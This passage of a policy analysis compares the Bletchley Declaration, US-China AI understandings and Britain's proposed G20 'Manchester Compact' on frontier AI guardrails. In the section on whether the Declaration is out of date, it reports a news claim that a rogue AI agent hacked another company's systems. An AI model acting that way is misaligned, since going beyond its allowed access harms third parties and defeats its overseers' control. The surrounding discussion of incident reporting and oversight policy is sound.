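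The Compact covers much of the same ground as the Declaration without mentioning it. The first guardrail restates the concern about "issues of control" as a goal, and the fourth addresses misuse. The second and third go further by calling for incident reports and outside checks, which the Declaration does not call for. Burnham's speech makes clear that he thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, but his four guardrails do not include that claim, so G20 members could agree to all four without stating it.

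It is odd that a British prime minister launched an agreement on AI safety without mentioning the earlier Bletchley Declaration, especially as it would help him. Fifteen of the G20's 19 countries are parties to it, as is the EU, and only Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa are not. Burnham may have wanted a fresh start, or to avoid reminding people of a summit held by a Conservative government. He may also have thought the name would not help him with Trump.

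### First reactions, and Miami

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (early December 2026) supports using the G20 presidency to pursue guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so any single member can block the Compact there, whereas a lone objector in the General Assembly can be outvoted.

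Earlier American and Chinese statements are the best guide to how each government is likely to answer. China should accept the central principle easily, since Xi used almost the same words at the White House. It would find independent checks on Chinese developers harder to accept, especially if a British institute carried them out. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders 11 days before Burnham's announcement that he would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI. But he had also agreed with Xi on minimum guardrails, so he might accept a short, voluntary Compact. If Britain asks for a new body to do the checking, the request will conflict with the position American officials took at Chapel Hill.

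As of 5 December, the G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami in the middle of the month, when Trump and Xi are to hold their fourth meeting of the year. Britain plans to publish details of new international standards before the summit for members to discuss. The discussion may be limited, because Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the agenda, according to his sources.

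### The three candidates

A government that wants the world to agree on something about frontier AI could now start from the Declaration, from what the United States and China have agreed, or from the Compact:

| | Bletchley Declaration | US-China understandings | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the text | Finished in 2023 | Fact sheets, official accounts and interviews | Four proposed guardrails, for agreement in 2027 |
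| Content | Warns of catastrophic harm and loss of control, and asks little of anyone | A dialogue, an incident channel, human involvement in military decisions and undefined guardrails | Human control, incident reporting, independent checks and protection against misuse |
| Breadth | 29 countries and the EU | Two countries | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, if they all agree |
| American support | Given under Biden, unlikely now | Given | Possible if the text is voluntary and creates no new body |
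| Chinese support | Given, and likely again | Given, at least in general terms | Likely on human control, doubtful on independent checks |

The US-China understandings have the support that the other two need, but they contain very little for anyone else to endorse. A country without frontier developers has no use for a channel between Washington and Beijing. The Assembly could still welcome the understandings, as it welcomed a treaty between the United States and Russia on nuclear warheads in 2002. Neither power would be likely to object, and other governments would put on record that they expect the talks to continue, without committing themselves to anything.

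The Compact has the most useful content of these texts but is the least certain to exist. Fewer countries would agree to it than have agreed to the Declaration, but Russia would be among them, and the African Union would represent 55 states, nearly all of which are missing from the Declaration. It would still be written by a limited group without the rest of the UN, though that group would be more varied than the G7.

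### Is it safer to keep the old wording?

Supporters of the Declaration can argue that 2026 is a bad year to start drafting a new agreement. The American government was willing to help in 2023, but anyone drafting now would have to negotiate with an administration that opposes UN work on AI. The last two summits dropped frontier risk, and the G20 ministers at Chapel Hill agreed to keep regulation light. The Compact could likewise end up as a few sentences on trustworthy innovation.

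A weak Compact could also do some damage. Governments tend to cite their latest text, so if the Compact mentioned human control but not catastrophe, they would have a reason to stop citing the Declaration's stronger warning from 2023. The Declaration's supporters therefore have reason to want its language in Burnham's text, even if they hope he succeeds.

The Declaration can only loosely be called an agreed text, because Biden's government agreed to it and Trump's would have to decide again. Putting it to a vote would reopen the question of US support in the forum where the United States has most firmly refused to discuss AI. Any member could also propose amendments, so the wording would stay fixed only if a majority wanted it to. Using the Declaration would mainly reduce a sponsor's drafting work, and the sponsor would still have to do nearly all the persuading.

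### Is the text out of date?

The governments at Bletchley Park were worried about what models might become able to do, but by 2026 they had actual incidents to consider. Geo News reports that a rogue OpenAI agent, a program that acts with little human supervision, hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested that someone had used AI tools, although the investigation was not finished.

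The most obvious gap in the Declaration is therefore incidents. It does not ask developers to report them or governments to tell each other about them. Both newer initiatives do deal with the subject: Trump and Xi have agreed on a channel for incidents, and Burnham wants developers to report them quickly. If sponsors could add only one thing to the Declaration, this would be a sensible choice, because the United States and China have already accepted a version of it between themselves. (Washington might of course accept it there and refuse it in New York.)

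Self-improving AI is a harder case because the Declaration does not mention AI systems that do AI research, and its parties treated the pace of progress as something people set. Its phrase "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" is broad enough to cover a system that improves itself in ways nobody can follow. But a delegate in 2027 might reasonably want the Assembly to explicitly name self-improvement, which the British prime minister calls a tipping point.

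The Declaration's agenda is more out of date than its warning about the risks. The parties mainly promised to study those risks, and they have since received two International AI Safety Reports and one report from the UN's Panel. Endorsing a promise to build a shared scientific understanding would now look slow, and the governments making that promise would be partly responsible for the delay.

Defenders can answer that vague texts stay relevant for longer. Models have become more capable since 2023, so the warning about catastrophic harm matters more now than when the parties agreed to it. They can also say that a text can identify a risk without saying how to address it. The Assembly could endorse the warning first and leave incident reporting and independent checks to the Compact or some later text. This works if a later text follows, but otherwise the UN will have approved a statement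 that was already three years out of date.

Forcing a vote would also risk putting the United States on record against the Declaration for the first time. The United States is a party to the Declaration and has never disowned it, so other governments can quote the text to American officials. Britain, which would normally lead the campaign, has a further reason to hold back, because it needs Trump's agreement for the Compact in the same year.
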